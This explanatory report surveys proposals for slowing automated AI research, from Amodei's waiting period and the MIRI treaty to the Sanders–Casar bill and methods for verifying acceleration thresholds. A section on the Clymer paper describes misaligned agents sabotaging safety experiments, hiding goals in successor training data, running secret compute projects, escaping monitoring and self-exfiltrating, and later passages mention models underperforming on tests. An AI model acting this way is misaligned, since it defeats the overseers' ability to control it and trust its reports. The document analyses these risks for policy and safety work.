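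*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal in full. The wait applies to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", and a qualified agency could make it much longer. The proposal bars only work on the capabilities of future frontier models, so a company could use the new model for safety research immediately. *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (Gupta) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

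The fifth principle would let the government block the training or use of a model whose capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safety and security, according to the Greek outlet Infocom. Unlike the promise Anthropic dropped in February, this if-then commitment would have the force of law and bind the company's American rivals too. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply.

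### How much a wait slows research

Suppose a company takes 120 days to build a model and starts each one only once it is allowed to use the previous one in its research. A 90-day waiting period lengthens the cycle from 120 days to 210. If AI then cuts the building time to 40 days, the cycle falls to 130 days, still slightly longer than it was without the waiting period or AI's help.

| Wait | Cycle when building takes 120 days | Cycle when building takes 40 days | Speed-up |
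|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 40 days | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 134 days | 54 days | 2.5 |
| 60 days | 180 days | 100 days | 1.8 |
| 90 days | 210 days | 130 days | 1.6 |

In practice, a company would keep working during the wait with help from its older models. Suppose the newest model would triple the pace of research and the previous one doubles it. If the company starts at once with the older model, it finishes the successor in 60 days. The newest model would have cut that to 40, so the wait delays the successor by 20 days rather than 90. But no model can help build another until it is 90 days old, so a chain in which each model helps build the next can grow by only about four models a year, however many the company trains.

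A fixed wait also becomes stricter as research speeds up. Under a 90-day wait, a company that finishes a model every 120 days can use its newest one for the last 30 days of each cycle. If it finishes one every 40 days, its research always runs two or three models behind. AI Futures Project saw a political advantage in this kind of rule, since people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect the rule to impose little burden.

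Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of 60-to-90-day waits beginning in January 2027. They would delay AI that fully automates AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the delays would be much longer if research stopped during every wait.

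Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, but Amodei's wording would let a company avoid waiting by improving in small steps. If "significantly greater" meant five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a company could train a series of models, each four points better than the last, and never have to wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the best one that has already completed a wait.

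### Anthropic's 14 days and its delayed training run

Anthropic is trying a much shorter wait of 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable, though alignment, security and safety work are exempt. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the company may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*. If Anthropic finished a model every 120 days, its researchers could use the newest one for capabilities research on 106 of those days. Lifland estimates that keeping up the 14-day wait would delay his two milestones by about two and four weeks, and he also values the practice.

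The company has also postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei says no safety or security incident prompted the decision. The Straits Times reports that the delay allowed Anthropic to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Infocom, dozens of people from technical teams have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 more are due to follow.

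The six-week delay probably slows AI less than the 14-day one. In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Research on algorithms continues in the meantime, so the training run starts later but with better methods. The main benefit is therefore the security and alignment work Anthropic does during the six weeks.

### The AI Futures Project's longer wait

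In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested a wait at least three times as long as Amodei's. It was one of four options for slowing American companies:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies could, for example, have to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training.
- **Minimum shares of compute.** At least 70% might go to serving customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for research on capabilities.
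- **An age limit.** Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some nine months earlier.
- **A ceiling on risk.** Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government might require it to stay below a 1% existential risk per month.

AI Futures Project would start with the simplest option and work towards the harder ones, but would use either the compute shares or the age limit, not both. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety share. A company that secretly used it for capabilities research would then be paying for discoveries its competitors could use.

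With a new model every four months, the nine-month limit would keep a company's research two or three models behind. This would delay when AI becomes able to sabotage research or align its successor with itself. The public would also usually get new models before companies could use them for AI research, which would give society time to respond. The limit could instead be a maximum score on a capability index.

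The age limit allows faster progress than fixed shares of compute at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones, where time is worth more. In August, the AI Futures Project thought a well-run risk ceiling would work even better. For example, it would reward a company for choosing a safer design or withdrawing a model caught misbehaving. But it depends on the assessors' judgement, and companies would press them for favourable estimates. By December, Lifland thought this kind of approach was wrong for now and preferred to cap the compute companies use for AI research. He therefore disagrees with Amodei's fifth principle, though he still thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models.

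### Gradual and adjustable limits

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Felipe Calero also wants to limit research compute, though he isn't sure a slowdown will ever be desirable. He argues that a short pause may gain nothing, because preparation does the most good in a "critical window" just before AI becomes dangerous. Suppose AI would take 12 months to pass through that window. After a six-month pause beforehand, the window would still last only 12 months, and possibly less, because chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause and companies would then catch up quickly. Halving the pace of progress throughout the window would extend it to 24 months.

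Nobody knows exactly where the window begins, so he wants limits that regulators can tighten or loosen. He would still accept a pause in some cases, such as when danger arrives without warning. Any limit becomes harder to enforce as the backlog of unused improvements grows, because more countries and companies can then exceed it. A gradual slowdown allows some of those improvements to be used, which reduces the backlog.

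Calero would aim each limit at the layer of the technology that the danger comes from. A ban on new data centres would hit ordinary AI use and scientific systems such as AlphaFold as well as frontier research. A flat tax on AI use would do little about dangers that come from a model's capabilities rather than from how widely people use it. For runaway AI research, he proposes:

- a yearly cap on the compute each company uses for research and development
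- a tax that rises as a company approaches its cap
- a separate cap on single training runs, so that a company can't put its whole allowance into one enormous run.

A company with an approved safety case would get a higher research cap. To address mass unemployment, he would instead tax the use of the most capable models if evidence showed they were replacing workers.

By these standards, Amodei's waiting period targets the right layer, and an agency could adjust its length. But it doesn't limit how much compute a company can use for research with older models.

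Calero thinks no single measurement can show when to start slowing down. He would combine gains in researcher productivity, the share of compute that AI uses for research inside companies, and growth in scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Officials may act too slowly, so the limits could tighten automatically when these measurements pass set levels. Alternatively, the limits could tighten or loosen on a schedule unless officials override it.

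Adding triggers to a waiting period would bring back the problem of measuring a speed-up, but measurement errors would do less harm. If the wait rose from 60 to 90 days when benchmark scores began growing twice as fast, a false reading would keep one model out of research for an extra 30 days, whereas a false reading under OpenAI's policy could halt development altogether.

### Why not a full pause?

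Many critics think the wait is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop rather than slow down. Even if AI needed six more generations to reach the most dangerous level, which he considers optimistic, a 14-day wait for each would add only 84 days. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports similar criticism from safety experts and from Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence.

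Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wrote in the September essay that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so he also sees a long delay as harmful.

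The main disagreement is about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland expects the work to take many years, longer than the American lead over China allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Two extra months make little difference if Lifland is right, but they could matter a great deal if only a few more months of testing and security work are needed.

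### Who would benefit?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argues that such rules let companies that can afford many lawyers shut out newcomers. He also objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

The charge about newcomers applies more to the required assessments and tests, which take staff and money, than to the wait, which would not affect a startup without a frontier model. The worry about officials applies mainly to the agency's power to lengthen the wait and to the fifth principle, since a fixed wait treats every frontier company alike. Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a defined administrative process, so that they are not arbitrary or secret. The agency would need similar rules for extending a wait,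 or it could use extensions to punish a company it disliked.

Others distrust Amodei himself. After the September essay, Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should police itself. The second essay partly answers him by asking for legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that the outside evaluators would come from a network with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. This concern applies to any scheme that relies on outside evaluators, and is a reason to have strict conflict-of-interest rules or to have a government agency do the checking.

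### Would China overtake?

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts", 80,000 Hours reports in *China’s AI runs on American chips*. In September, Amodei accepted that a slowdown must not use up the lead. He proposes to protect it by keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from China, blocking Chinese access to foreign data centres, and improving security, according to The National. He would also crack down on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model.

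ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. Limits on how American companies do research would therefore shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If China did not slow at all, Lifland's two-month delay would use up about a third of a six-and-a-half-month lead, and his later delay of three and a half to five months half to three-quarters of it. The actual loss should be smaller because Chinese developers would have less new American work to copy.

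But a new model could still be released during Amodei's waiting period, so a Chinese developer that got access to it could use it for AI research before its American maker was allowed to. The maker could prevent this by delaying the release too. ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the American lead and perhaps widen it. With a delay, the public would lose the early access that the AI Futures Project sees as a benefit, and the company would lose months of revenue from its best model.

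### Checking that a company waits

Outsiders have little way to confirm that Anthropic is keeping its word. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the new run begin. Anthropic's October filing for investors provides some supporting evidence. It mentions a delay to pretraining of more than a month, and the company had a legal reason to keep the filing accurate.

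The 14-day wait is harder to confirm because Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. A better method for finding errors in training data, for example, could make the next model both safer and more capable. AI Futures Project thinks auditors who can see what a model is doing could learn to tell when it is helping with AI research. The group would exempt safety research if possible, but not if the exemption made the rule too complicated or too easy to abuse. It also suggests letting AI do safety research only on the share of compute whose results the company publishes.

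A law would also have to define when the wait begins, because developers often start using a model before they finish training it. If the wait began when pretraining ended, much of it could pass during post-training, before the finished model existed. If it began only when all training ended, the law would also have to bar unfinished versions from research. Once the start date was defined, auditors could check a company's usage logs to see whether anyone had used the model for capabilities research before the wait ended.

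## Red lines, treaties and bans on self-improving AI

Under Amodei's waiting period, a company could still use every new model to help build its successor once the wait was over. Some scientists, researchers and legislators would go further and ban AI from improving AI without human approval, or ban superintelligence altogether, whether or not anyone has measured a speed-up.

Supporters of a rule set in advance point to the weaknesses of measured thresholds. A company can confirm a doubling in the pace of research only after the faster research has happened, so a rule that waits for proof would apply late, when AI is most useful to the company and the company has the most to lose by stopping. A rule set in advance may stop research that would have been harmless. Its supporters accept that risk because people can make up for a delay but not for a catastrophe that kills everyone.

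Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project also argue against judging models one at a time, Common Dreams reports. They say neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so they expect companies to carry on dangerously with official approval.

### The 2024 red line

In March 2024, scientists from several countries met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In the resulting statement, scientists including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, called for a red line that would bar AI from improving itself or another AI without people's explicit approval and help.

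The red line doesn't specify a speedup multiple or a baseline, because it concerns who takes part in the research rather than how fast the research goes. AI that tripled the pace of research would not cross it if people approved and helped with every step, but an AI that retrained itself overnight without permission would, even if the improvement was tiny.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Approval could mean that a person checks each change an agent makes, or that a manager signs off on a month of agents' work. Anthropic would probably fail the first test, since its agents' actions are checked by an automatic monitor rather than a person. It might pass the second, because in August it rated none of its research as done without people.

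Approval can also become a formality. A researcher who has to approve 200 changes in an eight-hour day has an average of 2.4 minutes for each. She could satisfy the wording of the red line without understanding what she had approved.

### Four safeguards at two thresholds

Clymer, who also wrote the plan for Magma, and his co-authors tried to make the red line more practical. They work at Chinese and Western institutions, and their paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They agreed on two thresholds and on two safeguards that developers should have ready by the time they reach each one.

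A developer reaches the first threshold when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether the developer would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers. If AI multiplies each person's output by the same factor, that happens once AI more than doubles it. This is close to the point at which a model reaches OpenAI's High level. By then:

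- The developer should thoroughly understand how it trains its AI, tests it and establishes that it is safe, even if AI does much of this work. It should not rely on AI to judge the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust that AI.
- The developer should be able to detect agents that misuse large amounts of computing power, for example on unauthorised training runs or on ways to escape monitoring.

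The first safeguard is meant to prevent sabotage by a misaligned agent, which could falsify a safety experiment or hide dangerous goals in the text it writes to train its successor. The second is meant to stop an agent from setting up its own secret project on the company's chips.

The second threshold is the point at which AI agents could dramatically accelerate progress towards catastrophic capabilities. In the paper's definition, the agents could get there within about a year, with little compute and no more help than a handful of people with general technical skills could give. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. By then:

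- The developer should quickly tell its home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models it uses only internally.
- The developer should have security good enough to stop AI from copying itself out, and to keep insiders and very well-resourced attackers from stealing its critical software.

Governments need the disclosures because they might otherwise learn of a danger too late to respond. When the paper appeared, the American and British AI institutes tested models only before public release. Theft also matters more past this threshold, because a stolen model could keep improving.

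Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". The thresholds are not binding, and the paper offers no specific metric for the second threshold, which AI may never reach. The definition is also loose about compute. "Little compute" means less than a hundred times what leading developers use for training, which is far more than a small group of thieves could get, so AI could cross the threshold and still be unable to improve quickly if thieves stole it.

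Anthropic has very probably passed the first threshold. A productivity gain of slightly more than twofold would be enough, and staff using its most capable internal model estimate theirs at about twelvefold. Developers need to stop misuse as well as detect it. In September, OpenAI's monitors caught an agent within minutes, but the company took more than two hours to stop it. The paper also calls for a response plan that restricts suspicious agents and, if necessary, shuts them down.

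According to the paper, most of the safety practices take more than two years to prepare. A company that started preparing them when the paper came out in 2025 would finish in 2027 at the earliest, after Anthropic had declared its own acceleration threshold met. This is good evidence that waiting for a measured speed-up leaves too little time to prepare.

### A treaty that limits computing power and research

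In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft treaty to halt the advance of AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, about three times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would be allowed but monitored. People could keep using today's AI, and the halt would last until development could continue safely.

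Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, would have to be registered and monitored. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Sixteen of them would then need

10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years, to reach the banned level. A cheat would need far more chips to finish soon, which would make the project easier to find.

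The draft also prohibits research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Without this ban, the limit on training would weaken every year as algorithms improved. If their efficiency tripled each year, then in about two years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that takes 10²⁵ today. The research ban is harder to enforce than the training limit because a better algorithm can start as a few lines on a whiteboard.

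MIRI's researchers prefer these limits to a capability trigger because nobody can reliably predict what a training run will produce. By the time a test shows that a model is dangerous, the model exists and someone could steal it. Governments that distrust each other can also agree on a count of chips more easily than on what a test result means. But the treaty would also stop many large models that would have been harmless. MIRI's researchers concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet, and that the treaty could become less effective the longer governments wait, as algorithms improve.

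### A convention when the intelligence explosion begins

A proposed international convention would let AI development continue for now but settle in advance when it must stop for negotiations. The trigger is the start of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up technological development about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A panel of leading experts would decide whether the trigger had been met, using technical benchmarks, AI investment and economic statistics as guidelines. The panel should act before AI could seize control or one country had become far stronger than all the rest, but late enough for politicians to see that the explosion was near.

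The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier development for one month at that point and holding a convention during the pause. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal models. The American government would probably still have the final say.

Delegates would draft treaties on any limits to further development, how much to invest in safety, and what protections AI must have before anyone deploys it. They would also decide whether many or only a few should control superintelligence. Other treaties would cover new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital minds, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. The convention could set the terms for building superintelligence, whereas the MIRI treaty would prevent anyone from building it until the dangers had been dealt with.

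A fixed starting point turns a gradual acceleration into an event that politicians and the public can prepare for. Delegates could also draw on better AI advice than is available now. If the American lead over China is four to eight months, a one-month pause would use up at most a quarter of it. The United States might still prefer to press on and take all the power for itself, but an agreed pause makes rivals less likely to steal models, cut off supplies or attack first. American leaders also have reason to fear what the intelligence explosion would do to their own position.

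One month is very short for such a long agenda. The San Francisco conference that completed the United Nations Charter in 1945 took two months, and it started from a draft prepared the year before. Much of the work would have to happen before the panel made its decision, and the delegates could extend the pause if they needed more time. The plan helps least if AI goes from the threshold to overwhelming power within days or weeks, because the convention might meet too late. A pause that started automatically would reduce this risk.

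The panel could also declare an intelligence explosion when none is coming, or wait for one while slower dangers build up. But governments that doubt one will happen might agree to generous terms because they expect never to have to honour them. Karnofsky saw the same advantage in if-then commitments.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until new rules are in force. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the announcement referred to the attack on Hugging Face. Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September and Casar introduced it in the House the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence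 ban*.

The definition of superintelligence changed in those three weeks. At first, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. A court might have applied this to models already on sale. The later version, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines a superintelligence as a system that exceeds human performance across most domains or can destroy or disempower humanity.

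The bill also bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people, or modify its own functions. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes Casar as saying the bill targets recursive self-improvement. In the press release, he describes the banned ability more narrowly, as AI developing new AI "instead of humans". That description would probably cover the automated researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028. The criterion about AI modifying its own functions could cover much more, including an agent that edits the code used to train its next version.

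The pause has a clearer boundary because it applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the MIRI limit. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure each year. Until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. Without an exception for repairs, the ban on fine-tuning would also stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a safety flaw.

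After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before releasing it. The department could order them to disable a dangerous system or disconnect it from the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A company that broke the law could lose its authorisation to operate, and people who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

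Some employees of AI companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban, and wants a "more measured approach".

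Both versions are still in committee. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that Democrats won both chambers in November. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress convenes in January. President Trump could still veto it, and he told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, so the bill is unlikely to become law while he is in office.

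A bipartisan House bill would require much less of companies. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from Democrat George Whitesides and Republican Pat Harrigan, would monitor how well frontier models can do AI research on their own, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office. It would give the government some of the information needed for an acceleration threshold, whereas Sanders and Casar would act without waiting for that information.

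### Lost benefits, vague definitions and defection

People could die because of a ban if more capable AI would have cured their diseases. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and he too expects AI to bring medical breakthroughs. His reply addresses the objection for existing models and for specialised systems below the computing limit, but not for the much stronger models from which Amodei expects the largest benefits. The MIRI treaty is easier to defend on this point because it would postpone those benefits until development is safe instead of giving them up for good. How long people should be willing to wait depends mostly on how likely they think a catastrophe is. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill in a personal capacity, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome on the present path, and for someone who believes that, even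 a very long delay is worthwhile.

The definitions are a more serious weakness. TechRadar points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across enough abilities become unacceptable. Computers have exceeded people at some tasks for decades, and there is no agreed list of "most domains". A company unsure where the threshold lies might stay well below it if crossing it could mean prison, which supporters of a ban would welcome. But prosecutors would struggle to prove that someone recklessly crossed a threshold that experts cannot locate. The pause avoids much of this problem by using a numerical threshold, and the new department could write similar tests for the ban.

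If the United States stopped and China did not, the ban might only change who builds superintelligence first. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and to use tools such as export controls against superintelligence abroad. Casar acknowledges that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. He answers that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's own risk tolerance. This is a good argument for regulation, but it does not address foreign competitors.

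The length of the pause matters because China could catch up during it. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would take about a year if American companies halted. Federal agencies often take longer than that to write a major rule, and this department would first have to be created and staffed. Congress could reduce the risk by giving the work to an existing agency at first, or by starting the pause only once China had agreed to one. Roll Call reports that Sanders urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi Jinping, including a ban on superintelligence, and that Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

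## The call for a verified slowdown, and how a threshold could be checked

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They did not ask for a slowdown yet. If governments ever tie a slowdown to how many times faster AI makes research, someone outside the companies will have to confirm that figure, and for now outsiders can do that only with a company's help.

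### What the employees asked for

The letter came out on 28 July with 1,324 signatures, according to Willison. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now at Safe Superintelligence. The signatories write that the world may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. But they say every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the technical tools or institutions to slow everyone together. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools and institutions, according to the extract in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

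It makes sense to build the ability to carry out a verified slowdown first, because that takes longer than deciding to use it. A government that waited until it was sure it wanted a slowdown would have only crude methods, such as shutting down data centres. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, argues that companies and governments that skip this groundwork will either fail to coordinate or have to do it by much worse means. People who doubt that a slowdown will ever be necessary can also support the request, since it commits nobody to one. OpenAI backed the letter in a statement that thezvi quotes, but said only that it expects AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world has to limit its pace.

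American officials already had some power over releases. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. But a company that can't release a model can still use it in its own research, so this power doesn't cover the work the signatories want to be able to slow.

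Fortune calls the letter's wording careful and slightly vague. The signatories don't specify how large a speedup would count, what it would be measured against, or who would decide. This probably made it easier for employees of rival companies to sign, but it leaves the hardest choices for later.

### The Institute for Progress's assessment

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington innovation policy think tank, examined three claims behind the letter. The first is that companies are close to fully automating AI research. IFP considers this uncertain but supported by data. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have given estimates of about 2028, and a simple forecast by METR has AI doing more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

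IFP is less sure that automation will speed up progress. Anthropic's benchmarks showed a faster trend with its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August. Full automation might only maintain the current trend if compute runs short or ideas get harder to find. METR's November study has since strengthened the case for a speed-up, at least at Anthropic.

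The second claim is that automating AI research would pose serious risks. IFP finds this plausible but hard to evaluate. Its concerns, which are close to Davidson's, are that progress could outrun defences and safety measures and that one company could gain great power. In the worst case IFP considers, a jump in abilities like the one Mythos brought in cybersecurity would happen every week or every day.

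The third claim, that slowing research is a good response, depends on how governments do it. IFP proposes setting thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers, building applications, or improving safety and society's defences. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. IFP also fears that without a prepared plan, a frightened public would demand something worse, such as a ban on new data centres.

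IFP doesn't choose the thresholds but gives examples, including a set rate of improvement on benchmarks and an AI system finding an efficient attack on a widely used encryption method. Outsiders could confirm the attack much more easily than the rate, but it would be evidence of the risk of cyberattacks rather than of the speed of research.

IFP thinks most of its 23 recommendations are worth doing even if automated research turns out to be harmless. It wants Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing AI, and to let CAISI place staff inside AI companies. CAISI would write guidelines in advance on thresholds and what should happen if they are crossed. Other recommendations cover defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, tighter chip controls, and technology for checking how companies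 use their chips.

IFP wants companies to publish how fast their models improve, how they divide their compute, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones, but it does not want the law to require this. It would limit legal duties to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection, and documents describing how models should behave. So a company close to a threshold could withhold the figures that others need to apply it. Requiring companies to report these figures confidentially to CAISI would mostly solve this problem, and IFP accepts that some sensitive information should go only to the government.

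### What an outsider would have to establish

To check whether AI has doubled a company's pace of research, a regulator would have to establish the current rate of progress, the rate to compare it with, how much of the difference AI caused, and whether the regulator has seen all the company's work.

To find the current rate of progress, the regulator needs scores for unreleased models. Scores for public models lag behind and can also give the wrong multiple. Suppose a company's internal models improve by 30 points a year on some scale, up from 15 in the past. If the company's release delay grows by three months over the year, the public sees only nine months of that progress, or 22.5 points, and calculates a multiple of 1.5 instead of 2. Even with access to the unreleased models, the regulator may get scores that are too low, because models may underperform when tested.

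The company also controls most of the evidence about the past. According to The Indian Express, METR's study of Anthropic includes an unreleased model from 2022, and no outsider could have supplied that data point. An uncertain baseline makes the multiple uncertain even if the regulator knows the current rate exactly. For example, if the old rate was between 12 and 18 points a year, a current rate of 30 gives a multiple between 1.7 and 2.5. If the baseline is a counterfactual rather than a past rate, the trials described earlier can estimate only part of it.

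METR's finding that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration shows how hard it is to isolate AI's share. METR estimates that the company's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI caused more than half of the extra 0.9 and, for simplicity, played no part in the earlier pace, then without AI the company would now be progressing at between 1 and 1.45 times its old pace. AI would therefore be speeding up progress by a factor of between 1.3 and 1.9. Narrowing that range would take detailed knowledge of which discoveries mattered and how researchers made them, which is what companies guard most closely.

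Staff surveys are a poor way to check whether a threshold has been crossed. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case on automated research. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's case also relied substantially on non-public internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

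The last step, ruling out hidden work, is the hardest, because an evaluator who has seen three unreleased models can't tell from them whether there is a fourth. A company could run a project in a rented data centre abroad or give it to a contractor. It could also keep a new algorithm out of its models until the evaluators had left. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did any of this, but METR worked from data the company provided, and even the model names it received differed from Anthropic's internal ones.

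A company that would have to pause at a doubling has a reason to report less than a doubling, and it can do so without falsifying data. If it leaves out its newest model, the current rate might fall from 30 points to 28. If it chooses a slightly different past period, the baseline might rise from 15 to 16. The multiple would then be 1.75 instead of 2, and the company could defend both choices. True statements can also mislead. In August, Anthropic told the public that the acceleration had not yet reached a factor of two, and Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

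Even an honest company and a skilled evaluator may end up relying on judgement because no test settles the question. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and NDTV reports that members of METR's team disagreed with each other on some points.

A threshold needs a rule for doubtful cases, and that rule can matter more than a better measurement. METR's confidence interval for Anthropic's acceleration runs from 1.5 to 2.8. This result requires a pause if the company must show that the multiple is below two to avoid one, but not if someone must first show that it is above two. Neither the letter nor any of Anthropic's public promises settles who bears the burden of proof in such a case.

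### What each way of checking can reach

| Way of checking | What it can observe | Does it reach research speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | Whatever the law makes a company report | Only if the law asks for it, and then only as the company's own figure |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal models, records and staff | Yes, if their task includes it and the company gives them the data |
| Outside audits | Whether the evidence supports a company's claims | Yes, for claims about speed, but auditors may miss what the company leaves out |
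| Tracking of computing power | How many chips run, and roughly what kind of work they do | No, only a proxy |
| Shared measurements | Figures that people can compare between companies and years | It depends on the measure, and someone still has to check the data |

#### Disclosure duties

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish safety frameworks that also apply to models used internally. According to IFP, neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research, and neither would have made OpenAI disclose the attack on Hugging Face.

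Bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers to periodically send the Department of Commerce a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, comes closer to an acceleration threshold. It would require reports on an internal model that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. Such a capability is a leading indicator, but read literally, "when unprompted" would exclude models that speed up research because staff tell them to, which is how companies mostly use them today.

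Whistleblower protections may be the most useful disclosure laws for finding hidden work, because an employee who knows about a concealed project can reveal it even if it appears in no report. SB 53 protects employees who reasonably believe that the company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law. A secret speed-up might not clearly meet either condition, so a law that relied on an acceleration threshold should also protect people who reveal that a company's reported figures are false.

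#### Embedded evaluators

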